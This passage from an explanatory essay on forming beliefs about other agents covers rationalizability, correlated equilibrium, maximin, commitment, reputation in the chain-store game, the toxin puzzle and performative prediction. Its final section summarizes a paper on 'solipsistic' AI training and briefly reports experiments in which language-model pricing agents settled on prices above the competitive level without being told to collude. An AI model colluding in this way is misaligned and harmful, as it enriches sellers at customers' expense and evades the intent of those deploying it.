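Only low prices are left, and each baker earns 2. Anna only has to be rational herself for the first round, but for the second she must also believe that Ben is rational. In a game with a third round, she would have to believe that Ben believes she is rational, and each further round would require another level of beliefs about beliefs.

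In the earlier game, where the bakers choose between the station and the square, the procedure removes nothing. Anna may go to the station because she expects Ben at the square, and she can explain his choice by supposing that he expects her at the station. But Ben can reason the same way about Anna, and then they both go to the station and earn 1 each, even though both are rational and each believes the other is.

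Bernheim's example has two players, A and B, with four strategies each. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose their second strategy and earn 3. But A can also justify choosing her first strategy if she expects B to choose his third. B would choose his third if he expected A's third, A would choose her third if she expected B's first, and B would choose his first if he expected A's first. This returns to the start of the chain, so the reasoning can repeat indefinitely without either player expecting the other to make a mistake. If both players used only their first and third strategies and outguessed each other equally often, they would each earn 3.5 on average, which is more than in equilibrium.

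Bernheim concludes that Nash equilibrium is a hypothesis about psychology, to be used where it is plausible. It is plausible when the players have talked beforehand. If Anna and Ben agree that she will take the station and he will take the square, neither gains by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. It is much less plausible when the players haven't talked and there are several equilibria. Bernheim adapts Thomas Schelling's example of two people who have to meet in New York but haven't arranged where. Natives of the city tend to go to Grand Central Station, and tourists tend to go to the Empire State Building. If a native has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, the native has no obvious place to go.

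Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, show that two players' beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what probabilities the other assigns to her choices. But an agent still working out what the other player will do rarely knows those probabilities.

### If everyone starts from the same probabilities

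Robert Aumann added the assumption that players share a common prior, so their probabilities differ only because their information differs. He uses "information" broadly, to include upbringing and genes.

Suppose a friend of both bakers rolls a die each morning and sends each of them a one-word text. Neither sees the other's text, but both know this scheme:

| Roll | Anna's text | Ben's text |
|---|---|---|
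| 1 or 2 | station | square |
| 3 or 4 | square | station |
| 5 or 6 | station | station |

Suppose Ben goes where his text tells him to. If Anna receives "square", she knows that Ben received "station", so she earns 3 at the square and would earn 1 at the station. If she receives "station", Ben is equally likely to be in either place, so she would earn 3.5 on average at the station and 2.5 at the square. She does best to follow her text in both cases, and Ben does best to follow his if she follows hers.

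This is a correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of strategies in which each player, knowing only her own strategy, does best by playing it if the others play theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which one player's strategy carries no information about another's. Here the bakers end up in the same place one morning in three and earn (6 + 3 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 3.3, on average. If the friend used a coin instead of a die to send them to different places every morning, they would average 4.5.

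*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) shows that the friend is unnecessary. In Aumann's model, each state of the world specifies everything the players are uncertain about, including what each of them does. Whatever Anna knows on a given morning then replaces the text. If the players have a common prior, and each maximises expected utility given her information in every state, their play must follow a correlated equilibrium. Nobody has to roll a die or randomise on purpose, because the probabilities describe what the players don't know about each other.

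Anna and Ben were both rational when they met at the station, each certain that the other would be at the square, but a common prior rules out such a meeting. If Anna is certain that Ben will be at the square, the prior gives zero probability to mornings on which she has her present information and Ben goes to the station. Without a common prior, the players still follow a correlated equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Proposition 3.11* explains, but not an objective one, because each may be averaging with different probabilities.

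Not everyone accepts the assumption that two people should have the same prior. Savage thought that reasonable people with the same evidence could disagree, and the economist Stephen Morris has argued that it makes little sense to base probability on individual belief and then require everyone's beliefs to match. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls Aumann's defence of the assumption purely formal.

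Robert Nau gives a more practical defence in *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information*. He supposes that players reveal their probabilities by accepting gambles, and that an outsider must not be able to make a certain profit from them as a group. If Anna will sell for 55p a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and Ben will pay 75p for the same ticket, an outsider can buy from Anna, sell to Ben and keep 20p whatever the weather. Removing all such opportunities leads to something close to a common prior. This is a good argument about people who publicly offer to bet with anyone, as traders in a market do, but two bakers who have never discussed their beliefs can differ for years without anyone profiting from it.

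Frahm (2018), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, objects to a different part of Aumann's model. To check that following her text is Anna's best choice, we hold Ben's choice fixed and vary hers. Frahm thinks that Savage's theory also requires each player to be right about how the others would respond to every act she could choose. Suppose Anna goes to the station and Ben goes to the square, and each has correctly predicted the other's choice. If Anna had gone to the square and Ben's choice had stayed the same, his prediction of her choice would have been wrong. So the players can't both be right in every case and choose independently of each other. Frahm also proves that players with imperfect information can't meet the requirement.

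He acknowledges that the problem disappears if predictions may be wrong. Allowing for this seems a small concession. Anna can ask what she would earn at the square without supposing that Ben would have foreseen her going there.

In another of Frahm's examples, which matters more in practice, Mary and Joe agree to eat out after work. Mary is to book a table, but they forget to choose between two restaurants and can't contact each other. Mary expects Joe to ring the restaurants and ask where she has booked. She shouldn't hold Joe's choice fixed while she compares restaurants, because he will turn up wherever she books. Aumann's model doesn't fit this case, and Mary should use a response plan for Joe, as Ruth did for Tom.

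### What a player may expect

Aumann and Drèze (2005) argue in *When all is said and done, how should you play* that even when a game has only one Nash equilibrium, it isn't clear that the players should play it or expect its payoff. In *Rational Expectations in Games*, Aumann and Drèze (2008) therefore ask what a single player could reasonably expect to earn. They call an expected payoff rational if it can arise when rationality is common knowledge and the players have a common prior.

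To answer this, they list each of the player's strategies twice, as though Anna could go to "station 1" or "station 2", which are the same place. The rational expectations are the payoffs she can expect, once she knows her own part, in the correlated equilibria of this doubled game. Having two copies lets the theory distinguish a morning when Anna goes to the station sure that Ben won't be there from one when she goes thinking he might be.

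*Towards a Characterization of Rational Expectations* (Arieli, 2008) identifies the payoffs a player can rationally expect in a large class of games. A game in this class must have a correlated equilibrium that gives every combination of strategies a positive probability and leaves the player strictly worse off if she departs from her part. Her rational expectations in these games range from the most she can guarantee herself to her highest payoff in the table.

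The station game belongs to this class. The most Anna can guarantee herself is 2⅔, by rolling a die and going to the station on a six and to the square otherwise. Her rational expectations are therefore all the values from 2⅔ to 6. If Anna knew nothing about Ben and picked a probability arbitrarily, her best reply to it would also be worth between 2⅔ and 6. The ranges match because, as Arieli's proof shows, every belief a player could have about the others in a game of this class is consistent with common knowledge of rationality and a common prior.

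So Harsanyi's information helps a great deal in some games and not at all in others. In the pricing game, Anna's only rational expectation is 2. Aumann and Drèze show that there is also only one rational expectation in a two-person zero-sum game, where one player gains exactly what the other loses. But in the station game, Anna could assign any probability to Ben's choice, even with a common prior and common knowledge of rationality. She has to look for evidence about Ben, as Kadane and Larkey recommended.

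### Preparing for the worst

An agent who distrusts all her forecasts can instead use the maximin rule, which is to choose the strategy whose worst result is best. In the pricing game, the worst results are 0 for a high price, 1 for medium and 2 for low, so Anna chooses low. In the station game, she rolls the die if she is allowed to randomise.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern recommended that players in two-person zero-sum games choose the strategy whose worst-case expected payoff is highest. The most a player can guarantee herself in such a game is also the least her opponent can hold her to, and theorists call this amount the value of the game. The recommendation does not follow from their axioms for expected utility, although both are in the same book.

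The axioms of expected utility don't by themselves justify valuing a zero-sum game at its maximin value, as Edward McClennen pointed out in 1976. They concern lotteries with known probabilities and don't restrict what a player believes about her opponent. In *A Neo2Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1990) consider an agent who ranks whole payoff tables, where she controls the row and something else determines the column. They identify the extra axiom she needs to rank the tables by their maximin value.

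Suppose these are Rowena's utilities, and Colin wants to keep them low:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 1 |
| Bottom | 2 | 0 |

She can guarantee 1 by playing top. If we replace both rows with their average, she gets 2.5 on the left and 0.5 on the right whatever she does, so Colin can hold her to 0.5. If we average the columns instead, top gives her 2 and bottom gives her 1 whatever Colin does, so she can guarantee 2. Under the extra axiom, averaging two rows never makes the agent better off, because it weakens her control, and averaging two columns never makes her worse off, because it weakens her opponent's.

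Someone who maximises expected utility can easily violate this axiom. If Rowena is 80% sure that Colin will carelessly play left, top is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 to her in the original table. Averaging the columns lowers that to 2, so she prefers the original table. To accept the axiom, she has to treat Colin as an opponent who will use whatever control he has against her.

Hart and his colleagues also weaken independence, requiring the agent to keep her ranking of two tables only when she mixes both with something that doesn't depend on the row or the column. They warn that valuing games by what one can guarantee doesn't by itself justify playing the strategy that guarantees it.

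Maximin gives up a lot of expected value against people who aren't trying to do harm. Ben would like Anna out of his way, but he gains nothing from her losses as such. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that he will be at the station, going there is worth 6 − 5 × 0.3 = 4.5 to her. The die is worth 2⅔ whatever he does, so choosing it out of caution lowers her expected value by about 1.8.

### How far real people reason

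The economist Rosemarie Nagel tested how people form these beliefs with a guessing game in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). In the main version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, so no higher number is worth choosing. If everyone sees this, no number above 44.4 is worth choosing, then none above 29.6, and so on. Twelve rounds of this reasoning bring the limit below 1. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

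Nagel ran four sessions of this version, each with 15 to 18 people, for a total of 67. They sat far apart in a classroom and played four rounds. The prize for each round was 20 Deutschmarks (about $13), split if there was a tie. In the first round nobody chose 0, and only 6% chose a number below 10. The average was 36.7, so the best guess was about 25.

Anyone who trusted the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have done badly. The target was about 24.5, so 0 was closer than only those guesses above 49, and most people guessed lower than that. A guess of 25 would have been within about 3 of the target in each of the four sessions, where the average guess ranged from 32.9 to 39.7.

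The guesses did follow a pattern. Nagel suggests that people start from 50, the average if everyone picked at random, and multiply by two-thirds once or twice, which gives 33 or 22. Nearly half of the guesses were close to one of these numbers, and at most a tenth fit more than two multiplications. People guessed lower, with an average of 27, when the winning point was half of the average, and higher, with an average of 60, when it was four-thirds of the average.

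Nagel's pattern could have helped a newcomer forecast the result. If she had assumed that a quarter of the others would pick 50, half would pick 33 and a quarter would pick 22, she would have expected an average of about 35 and guessed 23. These shares are invented, but this rough model of how people think comes much closer to the result than an exact model of rational play. She still needs to understand the game to build the rough model, so Harsanyi was right that the theory can help even when the players aren't fully rational.

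A few careless players don't seem to explain the high average. When Nagel and John Duffy later replaced the average with the median, which limits the effect of extreme guesses, first-round guesses weren't significantly different. By the fourth round of the original experiment, the median guess had fallen to between 3 and 10, depending on the session, so equilibrium is a better forecast for people who have played before.

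The same shortfall may appear when people decide whether to reveal what they know. Suppose that sellers own cars worth £1,000, £2,000 or £6,000, in equal numbers, and can prove what their car is worth. If nobody does, buyers will pay the average, £3,000, so the owners of the £6,000 cars should reveal their value. Buyers will then pay only £1,500 for a car whose owner keeps quiet, so the owners of the £2,000 cars should reveal theirs too. Economists call this unravelling. According to *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025), experimenters have documented many cases of it stopping partway, and have suggested that the sellers don't reason far enough. The owner of a £2,000 car who doesn't expect the owners of the £6,000 cars to reveal their value will keep quiet and hope for £3,000.

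### Choosing a method

Which method an agent should use depends on what she knows about the other person.

| What she knows | How to form the belief |
|---|---|
| How he, or people like him, chose in similar situations | Start from how often they made each choice |
| What he wants, and that he reasons carefully | Cross out strategies in rounds, going no further than he is likely to, then use other evidence to divide the probability among the rest |
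| That they have an agreement, a custom or a shared source of information | Expect him to follow it, if he does best by following it when she does |
| Roughly what he wants, but not how he thinks | Divide the probability among several ways he might think, and work out his choice under each |
| That he is capable and gains from her losses | Use maximin |

If Anna's long record of Ben's prices conflicts with her theory that he would never choose a high one, she should usually trust the record, unless his circumstances have changed.

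Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua and colleagues introduced in 2009, divides probability among the ways an opponent might think. An analyst using it advises one party against an intelligent opponent. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) explains that she assigns probabilities to what the opponent wants, believes and can do, and to the kind of strategic calculation he is making. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) adds that the method does not require a common prior or try to find an equilibrium for all the players. It also requires fewer judgements than Bayesian game theory. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), a simple game with n players who move at the same time requires n − 1 probability distributions instead of n × (n − 1), which for four players means 3 instead of 12.

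Suppose Anna uses this method in the pricing game. She thinks there is a 30% chance that Ben prices high out of habit. She gives a 50% chance to his treating her three prices as equally likely, in which case his best reply is medium, with an expected payoff of 4.3 against 4 for low and 2.7 for high. That leaves a 20% chance that he expects her to reason in this way and choose medium, and so undercuts her with a low price. Her expected payoffs are:

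Medium: 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.6

Low: 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4

She should choose medium. If she lowered the chance of habit to 20% and raised the chance of undercutting to 30%, medium would be worth 3.9 and low 4.1, so she should choose low instead. Moving probability between the two versions of Ben who calculate would never change her decision, because medium earns 1 less than low against each of them. If she has time to learn only one thing about Ben, she should find out how often he sets his price out of habit.

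## When others observe the agent's policy and respond to it

Anna had to guess Ben's price because both bakers chose in secret. If Ben can see Anna's decision before he chooses, or has watched her long enough to know how she decides, her decision also influences his. *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, 2006) gives a small example. Row's payoff comes first.

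| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Row: Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up is better for Row by 1 whatever Column does. If they choose at the same time, Column can work this out and goes Left, so Row gets 2. But if Row commits to Down and Column sees this, Column does better by going Right, and Row gets 3.

Row can do better still by committing to a random choice. If she plays Up with probability p, Column expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so he goes Right when p is below 1/2. Row then expects 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p. At p = 1/2 Column is indifferent, and Row expects 3.5 if he breaks the tie in her favour. If he might not, she can play Up 49% of the time and expect 3.49. This works only if Column knows p but can't see which move she has drawn before he chooses. If he could, he would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and at p = 1/2 Row would average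 only 2.5.

Row is still maximising expected value, but the first step of the calculation has changed. Her list of options now contains policies as well as single acts, and Column's response plan has to include a reply to each policy. If π(a) is the probability that policy π gives to act a, the value of the policy is

V(π) = Σ P(r | π) × Σ π(a) × v(a, r)

where the first sum is over Column's replies and the second is over Row's acts. Always playing Up is worth 2, always playing Down is worth 3, and the even mixture is worth 3.5. The argument that Up is better in each column holds Column's reply fixed, which is a mistake if he replies to the policy.

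Row's advantage depends on how likely Column is to see her policy. Suppose he sees it with probability s, and otherwise assumes she will play Up and goes Left. Committing to Down is then worth 3s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 2s, which is more than 2 only if s is above 1/2. The even mixture is worth 1.5 + 2s, which is more than 2 if s is above 1/4. Row also has to be unable to change her mind. If she could switch to Up after Column had gone Right, she would get 4, and a Column who knew this would go Left.

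### Threats and promises to oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people make such commitments in practice. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this, so he won't believe the buyer's claim that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he would walk away, and the seller has to take $16,000 or nothing.

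The bet can fail in two ways. The seller can pay the third party a small sum to cancel it, which the third party has a reason to accept because he will get nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Or the seller may already have made a similar bet that he won't take less than $19,000, in which case there is no sale.

Threats need the same kind of support. If a shopkeeper warns that she will match a rival's price cut, and matching it would be in her interest, she is only telling the rival what to expect. But people also threaten things they would have no reason to do when the time came. The economist Reinhard Selten built his chain-store game around a threat of this kind. A chain has a shop in a town where another firm is thinking of opening. These are the payoffs, as Rosenthal (1981) gives them in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*:

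| What happens | Entrant | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Entrant comes in, chain cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant comes in, chain fights | 0 | 0 |

The chain wants the entrant to believe that it will fight. But once the entrant is in, fighting gives the chain 0 and cooperating gives it 2. An entrant who is sure the chain will then choose the better act ignores the threat and comes in. If the chain could bind itself to fight, it would get 5 if the entrant stayed out and 0 if the entrant came in, so the commitment is worth making if it has more than a 40% chance of keeping the entrant out.

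A known maximiser is also a good target for threats. Suppose a gang demands $100 from Ben and has bound itself to smash his $500 window if he refuses. He does better to pay, and if the gang knows he reasons this way, it will threaten him. Now suppose Ben can adopt a policy of never paying, and the gang can see this. It might still smash his window, perhaps to frighten his neighbours. Paying costs $100, while the expected cost of refusing is $500 times the chance that the gang smashes the window anyway, so he should adopt the policy if that chance is below 20%.

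Schelling (1980) concludes in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that it isn't always an advantage to be "inalienably and manifestly rational" in a conflict. He points out that England once heavily penalised anyone who paid off pirates raiding the coast. The law gave pirates less reason to demand money, though it looks cruel to the victims. The secret ballot works in a similar way, because a voter who can't prove how he voted is not worth intimidating. Both laws change what people can do, or the penalty for doing it, before anyone threatens them, so nobody has to become worse at calculating.

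### Twenty towns

A chain with shops in many towns seems able to deter later entrants by fighting early ones. Selten's game has 20 towns with one potential entrant each, and the entrants decide in turn after seeing everything that has happened before. Fighting costs the chain 2, and keeping out a later entrant gains it 3. With ten towns to go, a fight is worth its cost if it lowers each later entrant's chance of coming in by at least about 7 percentage points.

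Selten showed that fighting early entrants to deter later ones can't work if everyone is certain to maximise at every step. In the last town the chain has no later entrants to deter, so it would cooperate, and the entrant comes in. A fight in the 19th town therefore can't affect the 20th, so the chain cooperates in the 19th too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 entrants come in, and the chain gets 40 in total instead of the 100 it would have got if they had all stayed out. Selten called this a paradox because it is hard to believe that real firms would behave this way.

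Rosenthal thought the mistake was to treat the other players' rationality as certain. He asked people to imagine choosing between a sure sum and a gamble on another player. If they gambled, the other player would either give them $1 million and himself $1, or give both of them nothing. Most would have accepted less than $1 million for certain, even when he told them the other player was very sensible. Rosenthal therefore recommended treating games in which everyone sees all earlier moves as one-person decision problems. A player should assign probabilities to every later move, including her own if she might make a mistake, and work backwards from the end. This is St. Jules's position, stated for a whole class of games.

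In the chain-store game, Rosenthal allowed for a small chance that the chain will fight in the last town. He argued that the chance of a fight could be greater in each earlier town, until it is high enough to keep most entrants out. He left out the details, and the argument works only if entrants who have seen the chain fight once think it more likely to fight again. If their forecasts ignored the past, each fight would lower the chain's payoff by 2 and bring no later gain.

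Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, gave entrants a reason to learn from the past. In their version, entrants don't know whether the chain is ordinary, and loses 1 by fighting, or tough, and gains by fighting. Suppose an entrant gains 1/2 if the chain gives way and loses 1/2 if it fights, and entrants initially think there is a 10% chance the chain is tough. If the chain ever gives way, everyone will know it is ordinary and all later entrants will come in. Even an ordinary chain would therefore fight in the early towns, so nobody enters there.

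With 20 towns, the first 17 entrants stay out. The 18th enters because an ordinary chain would now fight him only one time in three. The chain has a 10% chance of being tough, so the probability of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, and he expects to gain 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If the chain fights, the next entrant raises his probability that it is tough from 10% to 0.1/0.4 = 25%. Even if the initial chance that the chain is tough were one in a thousand, the first 11 entrants would stay out.

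So the ordinary chain can choose each act by its expected value and still deter most of its rivals. When it estimates the value of fighting now, it has to include the effect on what later entrants will believe, just as GiveWell's estimates included another funder's response. The chain does badly if its rivals are certain that it is ordinary. Deterring them would then take something stronger, such as a contract that made the chain pay if it didn't fight.

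### Free information that does harm

An agent acting alone can't expect to lose by looking at free information before she chooses, because she can always ignore it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) calls this well known in control theory. The mathematician David Blackwell proved more generally that adding noise to what an agent observes can't raise her expected utility in any decision problem, and *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) restates his theorem.

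This fails when other people know what she will see. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) discusses two manufacturers who each choose how much to produce. In a small version with the bakers, the price of a batch of bread is 12 minus the total number of batches, and baking costs nothing. Anna can bake 4 or 6 batches and Ben can bake 3 or 4.

| | Ben: 3 | Ben: 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |
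| Anna: 6 | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |

If neither sees the other's choice, Anna bakes 4 because that is better for her whatever Ben does. Ben also bakes 4, and they get 16 each.

If Anna's bakery now has a window, Ben can see how much she has baked before he starts. When she bakes 6, his best reply is 3, because a fourth batch would lower the price too much. Anna therefore bakes 6 and gets 18 instead of 16, while Ben gets 9 instead of 16. Seeing her output makes Ben worse off, even though the information is free and he uses it correctly.

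Ben's case is consistent with Blackwell's theorem. Suppose he thought there was a 50% chance that Anna would bake 6 rather than 4, whether or not he looked. Without the window, baking 3 and baking 4 would each be worth 12 to him on average. With it, he would get 16 when she baked 4 and 9 when she baked 6, for an average of 12.5, so looking would gain him 0.5. The window harms him because Anna changes how much she bakes when she knows he is watching. If he could look without her knowing, he would still get 16. He would also get 16 if she saw him paint over the window.

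Information about nature can have the same effect, and it can harm everyone. Suppose one of the two bakers' ovens is about to fail, with equal chances for each. The baker whose oven keeps working will earn $100, and the other will earn nothing. Each baker's utility is the square root of their income. If they agree now to share the money equally, each gets $50 and a utility of about 7.1. If they both first learn from a free inspection which oven will fail, the baker whose oven will keep working won't agree to share, so each baker's expected utility before the inspection is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

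*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples of almost every combination, including games in which information helps only the player who doesn't receive it. More information does no harm when the players' interests are close enough. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which everyone benefits from more information. With the better information, these games have a single Pareto-efficient combination of payoffs, so one result is best for all the players at once. This class includes decisions by a single agent.

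Better forecasts can also hurt an agent who commits first. Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, consider a ranger who uses a machine-learning system to predict where elephants will be and then plans her patrols. In the worst case, the poachers know where the elephants are and respond to her plan. The paper proves that a less accurate prediction can give her a better result than a more accurate one.

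Conitzer and Sandholm's game shows how this can happen. Column goes Right only if Row plays Up no more than half the time. Suppose Row has to estimate this limit. If she estimates 51%, she plays Up 51% of the time, Column goes Left, and she gets 1.51. If she estimates 40%, she plays Up 40% of the time, Column goes Right, and she gets 3.4. The second estimate is ten times further from the true limit, but she gets more because it is below the limit.

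Handina and colleagues also prove that an agent can do better with a false prediction than with a true one. This can't happen if she uses the truth to work out her best commitment, since no other policy would do better against the same replies. But it can happen if she plays her part in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. A Row who wrongly believed that Down gave her a higher payoff than Up would visibly play Down and get 3, while a well-informed Row who played Up would get 2. An agent can avoid this problem by choosing her policy according to the replies it produces. In the paper's experiments on protecting wildlife and infrastructure, systems trained directly on the results of their decisions predicted less accurately than systems trained to predict, but got better results.

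### Whether to carry out the plan

A policy that was best to adopt can require an act that isn't best when the time comes. If the agent has bound herself to the policy, she has no further decision to make. Otherwise, philosophers disagree about what she should do.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published the standard example, the toxin puzzle, in 1983. An eccentric billionaire offers you $1 million if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you qualify, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning, and you can keep it even if you don't drink. You may not use tricks such as hypnosis or a side bet that would penalise you for not drinking.

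You would accept a day's illness for $1 million, so you would like to intend to drink. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you know tonight that you will see it this way, you can't intend to drink. Kavka concluded that we can't form an intention just because having it would benefit us, since intentions depend on our reasons for the act itself.

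David Gauthier thought a rational agent could do better. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always chooses the act with the highest expected utility for her. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them, as long as the result will be better for her than if nobody cooperated.

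Gauthier assumes that people can partly see each other's dispositions. Suppose two people get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the victim with 0. Half the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and a straightforward maximiser fools one of them with probability q. The expected payoffs are:

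Constrained: 0.5 × (1 + p) + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 1 + 0.5p − 0.5q

Straightforward: 0.5 × (1 + 2q) + 0.5 × 1 = 1 + q

The constrained disposition is better if p is more than three times q. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, its expected value is 1.3, compared with 1.2 for cheating. If q rises to 0.3, the values are 1.25 and 1.3, so cheating is better when cheats are hard to spot.

This is an ordinary expected-value calculation about which disposition to have. Gauthier makes the more controversial claim that if having the disposition is rational, so is acting on it, even when the agent would gain by cheating.

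Derek Parfit rejected this kind of inference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using a story based on Schelling's suggestion that a man could escape extortion by drugging his brain. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber has no reason to carry them out. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence, such as telling the robber to go ahead because he loves his children, is still irrational. Parfit calls this *rational irrationality*.

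Parfit's story shows that an act isn't rational merely because it comes from a useful disposition, but it is less clear that the story applies to someone who keeps an agreement knowing exactly why she made it. The best case against Gauthier's original view is a failed threat. If an entrant comes into town despite the chain's threat, and there are no other towns to consider, fighting gives the chain 0 instead of 2. It is hard to see why having made the threat should give the chain a reason to accept the lower payoff.

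Gauthier later accepted a version of this point. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he held that an agent should carry out a plan only if she will then be better off than if she had never adopted it. Someone who drinks the toxin gets $1 million and a day's illness, which is better than never having formed the plan, so she should drink. The chain would have had 2 without the threat and will have 0 if it fights, so it should back down. But an entrant who knows that the chain reasons like this will ignore its threats, so the revised rule makes assurances credible but not threats.

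Both sides of this dispute maximise expected value, so that principle alone can't settle it. Parfit's agent applies it to each act as she reaches it, while Gauthier's applies it to whole plans. An agent who hasn't decided between them can still forecast her own later behaviour. If she knows that she won't drink the toxin tomorrow, "intend to drink it and then drink it" isn't one of her options tonight, and she shouldn't count on the $1 million. If the rules allow it, she can make the plan possible by arranging a penalty for abandoning it, as Schelling's buyer did.

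### Populations that adapt

The agents who respond may also be a whole population that learns a policy gradually. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised the practice of using past data to estimate how inflation, taxes and spending affect the economy, and then using those estimates to choose new government policies. He argued that the estimates depend on what people expect, and that people change their expectations when the policy changes.

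Suppose unemployment is 5% when people correctly expect the rate of inflation, and falls by half a point for each point of inflation they didn't expect. People expect 2%. In past years when inflation reached 4%, unemployment was 4%, so a government might conclude that it can keep unemployment lower by keeping inflation at 4%. But once people come to expect 4%, unemployment returns to 5% and the extra inflation remains. The data correctly showed the effect of a single surprise, but that effect doesn't last under a steady policy because people learn to expect the higher inflation.

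Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general treatment of forecasts that change what they forecast in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They distinguish two things a forecaster might aim at:

- A *stable* policy is the best one given the behaviour it produces. Someone who adopts it, collects new data and calculates again will have no reason to change it.
- An *optimal* policy has the best result of all once each policy's effect on behaviour is taken into account.

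In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, always playing Up is stable, because Column responds with Left and Up is Row's best action against Left. The optimal policy is to play Up and Down with equal probability. It isn't stable, because Column responds with Right, and if Row took that response as given, Row would switch to always playing Up.

Suppose a bank forecasts the chance f that a borrower will default, and raises the interest rate when f is high, which makes default more likely. The true chance of default is 0.6 + 0.4 × (f − 0.5). The stable forecast is 2/3, because it produces a true chance of 2/3. Its average squared error is 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22. If the bank instead forecasts default with certainty, the true chance rises to 0.8 and the average squared error falls to 0.2, the lowest possible. This forecast overstates the chance of default, but its error is lower because it causes more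 borrowers to default, which makes their outcomes easier to predict.

The bank would reach the stable forecast by repeatedly updating on its data. Starting from a forecast of 50%, it would see 60% of borrowers default, then forecast 60% and see 64%, and so on towards 66.7%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated updating converges if the measure of error is well behaved and the population doesn't react too strongly. To find the optimal forecast, the bank has to know how borrowers would react to forecasts it hasn't yet made. It should also ask whether it wants that forecast, since "optimal" here refers only to the bank's error. An agent who cares about the borrowers would have to include the harm from the extra defaults.

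### AI systems trained as though others stood still

Much of this is standard in economics, but Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that the main methods for building AI systems ignore it. Developers train a system on a fixed collection of data, adjust it with a fixed measure of what people like, and test it on fixed questions. None of these reacts to the system, but people, institutions and other AI systems do once it is in use. They call this approach *solipsistic* because it treats other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

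Its central claim is that a system can undermine itself by exploiting regularities in other people's behaviour, because they then have a reason to change. Trivedi and colleagues define a policy as self-undermining if the adjustment that most improves its performance on past data makes it perform worse in use. Suppose Row has been visibly playing Down, so her data show Column always going Right. Based on those data, switching to Up appears to raise her payoff from 3 to 4. But once Column adapts by going Left, Row gets 2.

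The paper proves that this will happen if others react strongly enough and their reactions hurt the system's performance. Reactions don't always hurt, though. If Row had been playing Up, her data would show Column going Left, so a switch to Down would look like a fall from 2 to 1, but it would raise her payoff to 3 once Column responded. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. When rivals adapt in this way, the sellers gain at their customers' expense.

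St. Jules could reply that the solution is to forecast the reactions too. Trivedi and colleagues consider this reply and reject it for two reasons. The first is that the forecasts will fail. A powerful new system creates situations that have no precedent in its data, people may respond to the forecast itself, and there are too many combinations of agents to model. They point out that decades of increasingly sophisticated modelling haven't produced reliable long-range forecasts of financial markets.

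This is Manheim's objection with more evidence, and it gives a strong reason to distrust confident forecasts about a system nobody has used before. But it doesn't show that such a system should treat others' behaviour as fixed, or that a rough forecast of their reactions is worse than none. The government in Lucas's example didn't need an exact model of the public to predict that people would eventually notice 4% inflation.

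The other reason would apply even if the forecasts were perfect. People in open societies expect to be able to challenge decisions that affect them, and they disagree about values in ways that no single objective can settle. Trivedi and colleagues therefore treat legitimacy as a limit on which policies are acceptable, not as a benefit to weigh against others. An agent can respect this limit by excluding unacceptable policies before she calculates expected values. Someone who thinks only consequences matter would instead assign illegitimacy a very large negative value, and might accept it if enough were at stake. The axioms of expected utility allow the second approach but don't require it.

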